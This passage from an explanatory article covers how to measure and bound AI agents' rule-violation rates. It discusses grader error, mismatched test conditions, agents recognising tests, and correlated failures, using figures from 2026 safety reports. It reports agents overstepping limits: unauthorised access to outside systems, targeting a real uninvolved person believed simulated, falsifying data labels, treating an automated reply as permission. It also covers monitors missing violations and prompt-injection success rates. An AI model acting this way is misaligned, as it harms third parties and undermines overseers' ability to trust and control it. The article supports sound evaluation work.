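Another method was to have several teams write the same program and take the majority answer. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But engineers can't practically test whether the failures are independent, because coinciding failures would be so rare that they would have to watch for them for just as long. In an experiment Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coinciding failures than independence would predict. Anyone who uses a second language model to check an agent's actions and multiplies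 the two failure rates makes the same assumption of independence.

Many AI agents partly fit an exception that Butler and Finelli allow for systems that get inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system received one input a month and a test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to expect one failure, even at their extreme target failure rate. Similarly, a shop may get only three unapproved refund requests a day, while testers can run thousands of trials in parallel. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 60,000 trials for a single paper. That many clean trials, each on a different scenario, would lower the upper bound on the violation rate to about 1 in 20,000.

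Showing a rate of one in a million would still take 3 million clean trials, and grading that many is a problem. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, written 20 years after their original argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that cheap computing has made much longer tests feasible, but that engineers then have to trust the test set-up and the program that judges the results. If a grader misses half of all violations, 2,995 trials that it passes as clean rule out only rates of 1 in 500 or higher. Checking the trials it flags by hand would not help, because it does not flag the violations it misses. The article also corrects the common misreading that the original argument set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000. What testers can show depends on the system and the budget.

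Regulators have still had to set limits. British nuclear guidelines cited by Littlewood and Strigini did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed higher reliability had to have separate safety mechanisms. The equivalent for an agent is an external check. The international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that another part of the standard states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

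### Adding what testers already know

Before testing starts, testers may have good reasons to expect few violations, such as the record of an earlier version. Bayesian analysis combines these reasons with the test results, but the conclusion may then depend mostly on the starting belief. In one example from Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor starts out giving a system a 46 per cent chance of running for a million hours without a failure. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the assessor gives it only a 50 per cent chance of lasting another million.

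In a more cautious method, assessors state only the beliefs they can justify and assume the worst about everything else. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the lowest probability of future failure-free operation consistent with such partial beliefs. Suppose a shop has grounds to be 90 per cent sure that its agent's violation rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and has no opinion about the remaining 10 per cent. Before any trials, the worst-case probability of 1,000 clean uses is 81 per cent. After 3,000 clean trials, it rises to 89 per cent. Without the prior evidence, the formula for equally likely rates would give 75 per cent after the same trials.

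The gain is real but depends on the 90 per cent figure. A good record for an earlier version justifies that figure only if the new version is similar in the ways that matter, and nobody has a reliable way to measure similarity for software, let alone for language models.

The calculation also assumes that trials are independent. Salako and Zhao model failures that make further failures more likely, and show that assuming independence can then make results "extremely optimistic". Suppose an agent breaks a rule at 1 in 1,000 opportunities on average, but after each violation has a 90 per cent chance of committing another at the next opportunity. The violations come in long, widely spaced runs, and the chance of seeing none in 2,995 consecutive opportunities is 74 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if they were independent. Starting each trial afresh breaks up such runs, but thousands of opportunities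 within a few long trials cannot be assumed to be independent.

### Choosing when to stop

The exact bound assumes that testers fix the number of trials in advance. If they start counting again after each violation and stop when they reach 299 clean trials in a row, every agent with a violation rate below 100 per cent will eventually pass. An agent that breaks the rule 1 per cent of the time would need about 1,900 trials on average to pass, including about 19 violations. Restarting is legitimate only if testers have changed the agent, in which case the earlier clean trials no longer count either.

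Milder adjustments also weaken the evidence. Suppose testers plan 299 trials but, if they find one violation, extend the test to 473, the number the table above requires in that case. An agent with a 1 per cent violation rate has a 5 per cent chance of passing under either rule alone, but a 7.6 per cent chance under the combined plan. Testers can use such a plan if they write it down beforehand and calculate the error for the whole plan.

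*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* identifies a related problem with giving agents more freedom after a run of approved actions. If a person reviews each action and a rejection resets the count to zero, the final count includes only actions the person approved. The clean run therefore partly reflects how well the reviewer caught mistakes, but the operator wants to know what the agent will do without a reviewer.

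### Splitting a rare violation into stages

Some violations require several things to go wrong. To leak a confidential file, for example, an agent might have to open it, attach it to an email, choose an outside address and skip an approval. Testers can start the agent at each stage and measure how often it goes on to the next. Each of these steps is much more common than the complete leak.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses this method for tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task. It uses a published test in which Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of four stages. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would show, with 97.5 per cent confidence, that the chance of completing it in one run is at most 8.8 per cent. The same number of failures spread over the four stages lowers that limit to 0.088⁴, or about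 1 in 16,600.

That improvement holds for a single run from the beginning. Over many attempts, the risk depends on what happens after a failure. If the agent returns to the start after every failure, then on this record its chance of finishing stays below 1 per cent for at least 169 attempts at individual stages, or 185 with a computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, the figure is only 10.

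The method assumes that the only route to a violation is through every stage in order. It also assumes that, whatever has happened earlier in the run, the agent is never more likely to pass a stage in use than it was from the testers' prepared starting points. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test itself cannot check this second assumption. A shared cause can make it false. For example, an agent that misreads the confidential file as public in 5 per cent of runs may then attach it, send it outside and skip the approval in all of those runs. The leak rate would then be 5 per cent, even if the stages looked independent when tested separately. The method also does not help with violations that take one step, such as paying an unapproved refund.

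### Estimating rare violations from commoner ones

Testers can also use importance sampling, which makes violations more common on purpose and then corrects for it. They draw outputs from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then weight each output by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. If a violation has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the real model and 1 in 20 in the altered one, each occurrence counts as 1/500 of a violation. Testers would expect 25 violations in 500 samples, which gives an estimated rate of 25 × (1/500) / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

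Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this to estimate how often small open models comply with harmful requests. They matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 requests when asked once at temperature zero, but to 74 per cent at least once in 10,000 attempts at a higher temperature.

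Importance sampling requires the real model's probability for each output, which customers of a hosted model often cannot get. The altered model must also be able to produce every kind of violation that the real one can, or the estimate will miss some. Angell and colleagues tested single replies, but an agent's run may contain hundreds. The weights multiply from token to token, so a few of these long runs could dominate the estimate.

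In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate instead. They measure the probability of bad behaviour for each prompt in a small set, then use the ten highest values to fit a line for how the highest probability rises with the number of prompts. They extend the line to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

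This assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use, and that the line stays straight beyond the data. In the main test of worst prompts, the average error across all set sizes and models was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, and 34 per cent of the forecasts were too low. A developer could use these forecasts to decide where to test further. But a shop cannot use a forecast of 1 in 10,000 to confirm that its agent meets a limit of 1 in 5,000 if the forecast may be ten times too low.

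## When a measured rate does not carry over to real use

The argument's fourth premise is that a violation rate measured in trials also holds in real use. More trials make the estimate more precise, but they do not correct errors caused by a grader that miscounts violations or a test that differs from the agent's real work.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Reading 100,000 logs by hand would take far too long, so testers usually use a program or another language model as the grader. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 0.1 per cent of trials, and the grader detects 90 per cent of violations (its sensitivity). The grader also passes 99 per cent of clean trials (its specificity) and wrongly flags the other 1 per cent.

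| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a violation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean trials | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All trials | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The grader flags 1.09 per cent of trials, about eleven times the true rate, and only about one flag in twelve is a real violation. Most flags are false because the grader wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean trials, and this test has 999 clean trials for every violation.

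Testers who know how often the grader errs can correct for it. The flagged trials are the violations it detected plus the clean trials it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × v + (1 − specificity) × (1 − v)

Solving for the violation rate v gives

v = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, v is 0.00089/0.89, or 0.1 per cent, which is correct. But the correction is very unstable at low rates, because it subtracts the false-alarm rate from a flagged rate that is almost the same.

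| False-alarm rate the testers assume | Corrected violation rate |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | −0.01% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate can double the estimated violation rate or push it below zero. To know the false-alarm rate that accurately, testers would need people to check about 38,000 clean trials. Even if they knew it exactly, an estimate from 10,000 trials would have a standard error of 0.12 points, which is more than the violation rate. Sensitivity matters much less, since assuming 80 per cent instead of 90 raises the estimate only from 0.10 to 0.11 per cent.

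Having people check the flags is usually better. In this example they would read 1,089 logs and find 90 of the 100 real violations. The other ten are hard to find because only about one in 9,900 trials that the grader passed contains a violation. Testers can plant known violations in the logs and count how many the grader catches, but the result applies only to violations that resemble the planted ones.

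OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes a monitor that rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Every level 4 flag it has ever raised was either a false alarm or a response to a staged example. Level 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. In a simulation based on 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to its coding agent, GPT-6 Astra received 34 level 3 flags and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. A false-alarm rate of 0.06 per cent would produce about 33 flags even if the agent never misbehaved. The actual false-alarm rate is probably lower, because the four flagged cases that OpenAI describes do look like real overreach. The comparison between the models is more reliable than either model's rate, because false alarms largely cancel out if the monitor raises them equally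 often for both.

A grader also cannot count violations in logs it never receives. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The scan relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts where the model also had internet access. In August, Anthropic came across that set, which contained a fourth incident.

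### When the answer key is wrong

The errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, mentioned earlier, affect every trial of those tasks. Princeton's page on the other 26 tasks, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, lists the kinds of error. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details. Some tasks referred to past dates, which made the requested action impossible. Other answer keys contradicted the policy, which matters most for compliance because an agent that follows the policy then fails the task and has to break a rule to pass. For example, a key required the agent to cancel a flight that the policy forbids cancelling.

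In the worst case, an agent that always followed the policy would fail all 24 tasks and score 52 per cent. Its pass^8 would also be 52 per cent, so it would look like an agent with a fixed weakness. Testers should read the answer key for any task that a strong agent fails every time.

### The mix of situations

Software reliability engineers describe how people use a system with an operational profile, a list of the kinds of input it receives and how often each occurs. If kind i makes up a share pᵢ of the opportunities, and the agent breaks the rule on that kind at rate vᵢ, the overall violation rate is

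v = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

Suppose testers try a refund agent on three kinds of unapproved request, in equal numbers, but a shop receives them in very different proportions.

| Kind of request | Violation rate | Share of the test | Share of the shop's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer simply asks | 0.01% | 33.3% | 90% |
| The customer claims that a manager agreed | 1% | 33.3% | 9% |
| The customer forwards a forged approval | 20% | 33.3% | 1% |
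| Overall violation rate | | 7.0% | 0.3% |

The test result is more than twenty times the shop's rate, even though the agent is the same. If the testers publish all three rates, any shop can calculate its own rate from its mix of requests.

Developers often build tests from difficult cases because easy ones no longer distinguish between models. Failure rates from such tests are likely to be higher than those in ordinary use. OpenAI built several of its safety tests from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. Testing only simple requests is more dangerous because it underestimates the failure rate. In the shop example, it would give a rate of 0.01 per cent, a thirtieth of the real one.

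One weakness of reweighting the results is that people may change the mix of requests on purpose. Suppose fraudsters learn that forged approvals work. If requests with forged approvals rise from 1 to 10 per cent of the total and plain requests fall to 81 per cent, the shop's violation rate rises from 0.3 to 2.1 per cent, even though the agent hasn't changed. Rabanser and colleagues restrict their reliability measures to natural variation and accidental faults, so a good score is no evidence of how an agent handles deliberate attacks.

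The other weakness is that the test may leave out some kinds of request. If 2 per cent of the shop's requests are of a kind that nobody tested, the agent might break the rule on every one of them. Its overall failure rate could then be as high as 2 per cent, even if it never broke the rule on any other request.

### One sentence in the instructions

The wording of the rule is one of the things testers must match to real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. The instructions listed the systems Astra was allowed to act on. Internet access appeared to be on by accident, and earlier attempts at the exercise had failed, so Astra had an opportunity and a reason to go beyond the listed systems.

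According to OpenAI's summary of the results, Astra acted against outside targets in 60 of 499 trials (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention internet access. After AISI stated the limits more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 trials (0.4 per cent).

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) gives AISI's fuller results. The researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten scenarios that had most often led to such attacks. The attacks then occurred in 4 of 49 trials, down from 26 of 50.

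| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Original wording | More explicit wording |
|---|---|---|
| Results in OpenAI's summary | 12% | 0.4% |
| Ten scenarios that most often led to the conduct | 52% | 8% |

Both comparisons support stating limits explicitly. But the 0.4 per cent rate applies only if a deployer uses the same wording, and even with explicit wording the rate was about twenty times higher in the ten difficult scenarios. The fuller report gives a rate of 29 per cent for the most serious stage of the conduct alone, across all its scenarios with the original wording. Souly and colleagues had made the simulation more realistic after their early tests, which may explain part of the rise from 12 per cent.

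Other conditions also affected these rates. In the ten difficult scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82 per cent of trials. It always got the same automated reply, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement," and treated this as permission in 44 per cent of trials. A person who answered "no" would probably have prevented some of the violations, so the rates apply best to agents that run unattended. AISI had also switched off the safety filters that OpenAI uses in its products, so the rates describe the model rather than the product. Some trials ran out of time before the agent could get further, and longer trials might have produced higher rates.

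Different conditions can even reverse a comparison between two models. OpenAI tested whether agents keep to their authorised target by giving them cybersecurity problems that were extremely hard or impossible, with an easier but forbidden shortcut nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the shortcut in 55.4 per cent of trials and Astra never did. In AISI's test, however, Astra reached the most serious stage in 29 per cent of trials and Sol in 6 per cent. Both tests ran without safety filters. OpenAI cautions that its test used only two planted services and that a rate of zero there does not show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

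### Turning one incident into a rate

AISI became interested in this conduct after a cybersecurity exercise described in its *Incident Report*. In July 2026, AISI ran the exercise 122 times with several models that had access to the live internet. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted a person who had nothing to do with the exercise, and in its reasoning it described its targets as simulated.

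Investigators cannot get a violation rate from one run, but they can replay it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did this in four steps in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

1. They stopped the log just before the harmful action and had the agent's program summarise the work so far, as such programs routinely do in long tasks.
2. They edited the summary to include between 0 and 16 pieces of information indicating that the person was real and uninvolved, or that the internet connection was real.
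3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another model simulating the results of its commands so that nothing reached the outside world.
4. They repeated this 25 times at each of nine levels of information, for 225 trials per model.

Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued in every trial. When the researchers also added a section explicitly prohibiting the action, it continued in 3 of 25 trials (12 per cent, with an upper bound of 28 per cent). Twenty-five trials are enough to show that the prohibition usually worked, but not always. However, the prohibition was in a summary of earlier work. Järviniemi and colleagues note that a real operator would more often put it in the system prompt or the user's message, where it might have had a different effect.

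These rates apply only to an agent that has already reached the point of acting. To get the rate for a whole exercise, testers would have to multiply them by the chance that an agent gets that far. Testers can therefore use the replay to find out what would have stopped the agent, but not to predict how often such incidents will happen.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 new scenarios to find out whether the incident was a fluke. Mythos 5 reached the most serious stage in 60 per cent of trials and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Four other models reached it in 0.3 to 8 per cent of trials, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

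Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had a rate of zero, but their reasoning differed. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning was mostly about the limits of the task or the harm it would do, while GPT-5.5's was mostly about practical obstacles, such as a step it could not complete. An agent that stops because it is stuck may go further where the same step is easy, or after an upgrade makes it more capable. The 8 per cent rate for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because 153 of its 200 trials reached the context length limit before they were due to end.

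Asking an agent what it would do cannot replace observing what it does. In the replay, Mythos 5 continued in situations where it usually said, when researchers asked it directly, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five of the six other models in the main comparison showed the same gap, although for three of them it almost disappeared when the question was whether the person was real. An agent could therefore get full marks on a compliance test made up of questions about rules and still break those rules when it acts.

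The incidents also show why a grader's sensitivity may be lower on real violations than on planted examples. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found its monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning presented the action as legitimate. A grader that relies on the agent's reasoning is most likely to miss a violation when the agent has wrongly concluded that its action is legitimate.

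### When the agent recognises the test

An agent that can tell it is being tested may behave differently in real use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task that involved labelling data. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra falsified nothing in a further 20,000 control runs, in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do.

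With no failures in 20,000 runs, the formula for clean trials puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 in 6,700. But Apollo considers the low rates weak evidence about the model either way, because it had only three days for testing and Astra's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. This happened in 41.1 per cent of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the second-highest setting. The 30,000 runs also repeated a single task, so they provide little evidence about how the model behaves in other scenarios.

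The possible size of the error is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent recognises a share a of trials as tests and never misbehaves in them, and misbehaves at rate u in the rest. The measured rate is then (1 − a) × u, so

u = measured rate / (1 − a)

If Astra had recognised half of the 10,000 runs as tests and failed only in the other half, its failure rate in that half would be 0.34 per cent instead of 0.17, which is still low. If it had recognised 99 per cent of the runs, the rate in the rest would be 17 per cent. If it had recognised all of them, the rate in unrecognised runs could not be calculated. Astra's written reasoning may not show how many runs it recognised, because the reasoning may not mention everything that affects the agent's behaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra has more control over the contents of its reasoning than earlier models had.

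A situation that the agent recognises as a test has a share of zero in the operational profile, the mix of situations the agent meets in real use. Testers should therefore give no weight to clean results from such situations. Reweighting the other trials helps only if testers can tell which trials the agent recognised as tests.

Agents can also make the opposite error of treating real surroundings as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues separate suspecting a test of conduct from believing that nothing is real, because the first may make an agent behave unusually well, which makes the measured rate too low, while the second may make it less careful, which makes the rate too high. In 89 per cent of trials in their 100 scenarios, Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were made up. Its rate of 32 per cent may therefore overstate how often it would act this way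 against real targets. This is only partly reassuring, because in July Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated when they were real people.

Newer Anthropic models had much lower rates in the same test, but their reasoning also mentioned much more often that they might be in a test of their conduct. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned this in only 2 per cent of trials. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better behaviour. The newer models may respect limits more, or they may be better at recognising tests.

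The most promising remedy is to build tests from real use. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, each trial starts from a real conversation, and the new model produces the next turn. Another model, asked to tell the simulated logs from the originals, picked the simulated one as real 42.6 per cent of the time; 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of these trials, far less often than in Apollo's trials. The figure was 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original conversations, which were real work.

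OpenAI also repeated its comparison without the trials in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. In the remaining trials, Astra had about 57 per cent fewer flags at level 3 than Sol, compared with 53 per cent fewer in all trials. This makes it less likely that the difference between the models comes from recognising a test, at least when that recognition appears in the written reasoning. However, the conversations came from OpenAI's own staff, so the mix of tasks may differ from that of customers.

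### Failures that are not random

Suppose a refund agent treats any email with "Approved" in the subject line as a manager's approval. It pays every refund request that comes with such an email and no others. Because this agent does not fail by chance, repeated trials of one scenario will give a violation rate of either 0 or 100 per cent, and any rate in between could seem meaningless or misleading.

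In ordinary software, the same input always triggers the same fault, but engineers can still give a failure rate because chance determines which inputs arrive. Suppose a refund agent wrongly issues a refund whenever an unapproved request has a misleading subject line. If one unapproved request in 1,000 has such a subject line, the agent's violation rate is 0.1 per cent. At a shop whose customers often forward old approvals, the rate might be 5 per cent. Neither shop can use the other's figure, and testers who never include such an email will measure zero.

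Some of the failures in AISI's tests had triggers of this kind, although the triggers did not cause a failure every time. One was the automated reply that Astra took for permission. Mythos 5, when asked whether the person it was targeting was real, often argued that the person must be part of the exercise because their project contained a policy file for an AI coding agent, though many real projects contain one. Knowing about such a trigger is more useful than knowing the average rate because an operator can remove the trigger, for instance by changing the automated reply to "You do not have permission".

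A shared trigger is also dangerous because many companies run copies of the same model, which can all fail at once. Suppose 1,000 shops use the refund agent, and each gets one unapproved request a day. If the agent breaks the rule at random in 0.1 per cent of cases, the shops together make about one wrong payment a day. Now suppose the agent breaks the rule only when a payment company sends every shop an automatic message with "Approved" in the subject line, which happens on one day in 1,000. The violation rate is still 0.1 per cent, but the shops make 1,000 wrong payments on that day.

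Buying agents from different developers may reduce this risk but does not remove it. In the 100 scenarios, six of the eight models reached the most serious stage at least once, including models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Testing before deployment may not reveal the risk either, because thousands of clean trials that resemble ordinary days don't show what happens on the day the message arrives. An insurer that covers all 1,000 shops could easily pay for one wrong refund a day but might not have the money for 1,000 at once, even though the violation rate is the same in both cases.

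## Violation rates measured for payments, deletions and messages

Payments, deletions and sent messages are consequential actions, meaning they change the world and are hard or impossible to undo. AI companies have published several failure rates for them, but these measure such different things that an agent with a 0.1 per cent failure rate in one test may be no safer than an agent with a 5 per cent rate in another.

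### How often an agent asks first

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, which it released in July 2025, to ask the user before finalising actions such as a purchase or an email. It then measured confirmation recall, the share of occasions calling for a confirmation on which the agent asked for one. OpenAI reported these results:

| Kind of action | Confirmation recall |
|---|---|
| All relevant actions | 91.0% |
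| Sending high-stakes messages | 99.9% |
| Completing financial transactions | 100.0% |
| Changing permissions, such as who can open a document | 100.0% |

The denominator of the recall is the number of opportunities, so one minus the recall is a violation rate. This rate is 9 per cent for all relevant actions, but OpenAI considers that an overestimate, because in many of the recorded failures the agent had asked and the test was wrong.

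OpenAI gives no trial counts for these figures, but the rounding implies a minimum for one of them. A recall of 99.9 per cent means at least one failure, and a single failure rounds to 99.9 only if there were at least 667 trials. If there were exactly 667, the upper bound on the violation rate for high-stakes messages would be 0.7 per cent. The two scores of 100.0 per cent are much less informative, because ten trials without a failure would give the same score as ten thousand.

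Recall also doesn't measure how often an agent asks needless questions. An agent that asked before every click would score 100 per cent, and its users might soon approve every request without reading it.

The agent was supposed to refuse some payments rather than ask for confirmation. In a test of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, it refused 89.0 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for an earlier OpenAI agent, Operator o3. The 11 per cent failure rate is compatible with the agent's perfect score for confirming transactions, because an agent that wrongly agrees to a transfer may still ask before making it. The perfect score alone is therefore a misleading measure of how the agent handled money.

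### GPT-6 Astra in difficult office tasks

In September 2026, OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace software, including email, messaging, web browsing and sales tools. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar files and accounts, and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. It ran the models with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and get the user's approval. Users get this policy by default.

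| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Overall | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The policy cut Sol's violation rate on transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent, about as much as switching to the new model, Astra, which had a rate of 6.8 per cent without the policy. With the policy, two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, did nearly as well as Astra on transactions, at 5.3 and 4.6 per cent. The policy barely changed Astra's data-leak rate, which went from 4.3 to 4.5 per cent.

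OpenAI does not give the number of trials here either, so some of these differences are hard to interpret. With the policy, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3 per cent of cases and Sol in 7.4 per cent. A gap of this size could easily be due to chance if each model had 200 trials, but almost certainly not if each had 2,000.

The zeros are harder still. A printed 0.0 per cent is compatible with very different violation rates, depending on how many trials produced it:

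| Clean trials | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 170 | 1.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |

The middle row is a guess at the minimum number of trials for destructive actions. Without the policy, the three older models scored 2.4, 2.4 and 2.9 per cent. If those figures are simple proportions and every model had the same number of trials, each had at least 170, because no smaller number gives both 2.4 and 2.9 per cent after rounding. On those assumptions, Astra's 0.0 per cent rules out rates above 1.7 per cent and perhaps much lower ones.

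Another of OpenAI's results shows why a measured rate of zero should be read with this caution. Astra disrupted a service in 0.0 per cent of cases without the policy and in 0.3 per cent with it. Instructions to ask for approval are unlikely to have caused disruptions. The true rate was probably above zero in both sets of trials, and the trials without the policy happened not to include a disruption.

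### Why the coding figures are a hundred times lower

In OpenAI's simulation of its own staff's coding work, described in the previous section, the monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol. These counts give two-sided 95 per cent intervals of 0.04 to 0.09 per cent of tasks for Astra and 0.11 to 0.17 per cent for Sol. These are rates of flags, some of which may be false alarms.

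Astra's rate of 0.063 per cent on coding tasks is about a hundredth of its 6.8 per cent for unauthorised transactions. This does not show that Astra is a hundred times safer with code than with money, because OpenAI wrote the office tasks to tempt the agent into a mistake, whereas the coding tasks were whatever its staff had asked for. Most of the coding tasks probably gave Astra no opportunity for a serious violation. If one in 100 gave it an opportunity, the 34 flags would amount to 6.3 per cent of opportunities, close to the 6.8 per cent for unauthorised transactions.

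The two tests also defined trials and violations differently. An office trial covered a whole task, while a coding trial covered only the last turn of an existing conversation, so a violation in an earlier turn could not count against Astra. The office test counted specified outcomes, such as an unauthorised transaction, and the coding monitor looked for anything a reasonable user would strongly object to.

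A company can use the office rates to compare two models or to find out whether a confirmation policy works. The coding rate is closer to what OpenAI should expect among its own programmers, but OpenAI warns against reading it as a direct measure of safety elsewhere.

OpenAI reports one result per attack and another per 15 attacks for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. In one internal test, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, which included attempts to trigger unauthorised transactions and destroy data, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attacks on a scenario would succeed was 8.5 per cent for Astra, down from 27.0 per cent for Sol. The tests used different attacks, so one result can't be converted into the other, but part of the gap comes from repetition. If an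 agent had a 99.79 per cent chance of resisting each attack, independently of the others, it would still have a 3.1 per cent chance of failing at least once in 15 attempts.

### Figures from Anthropic and Google

After finding the four cases of unauthorised access mentioned earlier, Anthropic widened its search for this most serious kind of violation to about 481 million transcripts. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

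Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million, or one in 2.3 million if only the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed are counted. The original search, limited to cybersecurity tests with suspected internet access, found three incidents in about 141,000, or one in 47,000. This last figure is the closest to a rate per opportunity, because a model without a connection cannot break into an outside system. It is still a poor guide to future use, because all four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, where the instructions told models they were in an offline simulation but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

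In its September 2026 safety report for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that certain kinds of unwanted conduct, all aimed at completing the user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. A completion is a single output of the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in one task. If each completion independently had a 0.01 per cent risk of a violation, a task with 200 completions would have about a 2 per cent chance of containing at least one. Anthropic's rate per completion therefore cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's rate of 0.063 per cent of tasks to decide which company's model behaves better.

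A model that rarely misbehaves can still pose a high risk. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model as the best aligned Anthropic had released but also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk, partly because a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the later Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 is newer than all these models, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed its safety report in November.

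The AI Agent Index, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology-hosted catalogue of agents, records that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Computer Use to recognise high-stakes actions and added safety monitoring. These precautions do not show how often the agent acts without asking.

In an independent experiment, *PolicyGuide* tested older models from all three companies under the same conditions. It includes 24 airline tasks in which the customer wants a change that the policy forbids, and each agent attempted every task four times. Without added safeguards, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all four trials on 23 of the 24 tasks, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each did so on 18. The upper bound on the share of such tasks that an agent would fail at least once in four attempts is 18 per cent for Claude and 43 per cent for each of the other two. An agent could also fail a trial because of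 what it told the customer, so these are not pure violation rates.

### From a written rule to a blocked action

In all the measurements so far, only the model's own compliance prevented violations. An external check can reject a forbidden action even if the model attempts it. For a simple rule, the software might look up whether a manager has approved a refund and return an error if not. But company policies run to many pages of prose, which someone has to turn into such checks.

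Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, automate most of this work. Their system prepares the checks once for each version of a policy:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It may only pick conditions from a list that people have written in advance, such as "the cabin is basic economy", and link them to the agent's tools. It does this five times.
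3. A program compares each proposed rule with the list of tools, then repairs or discards any rule that could not work. Of the rest, it keeps those that turn up in most of the five attempts.
4. A program saves the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

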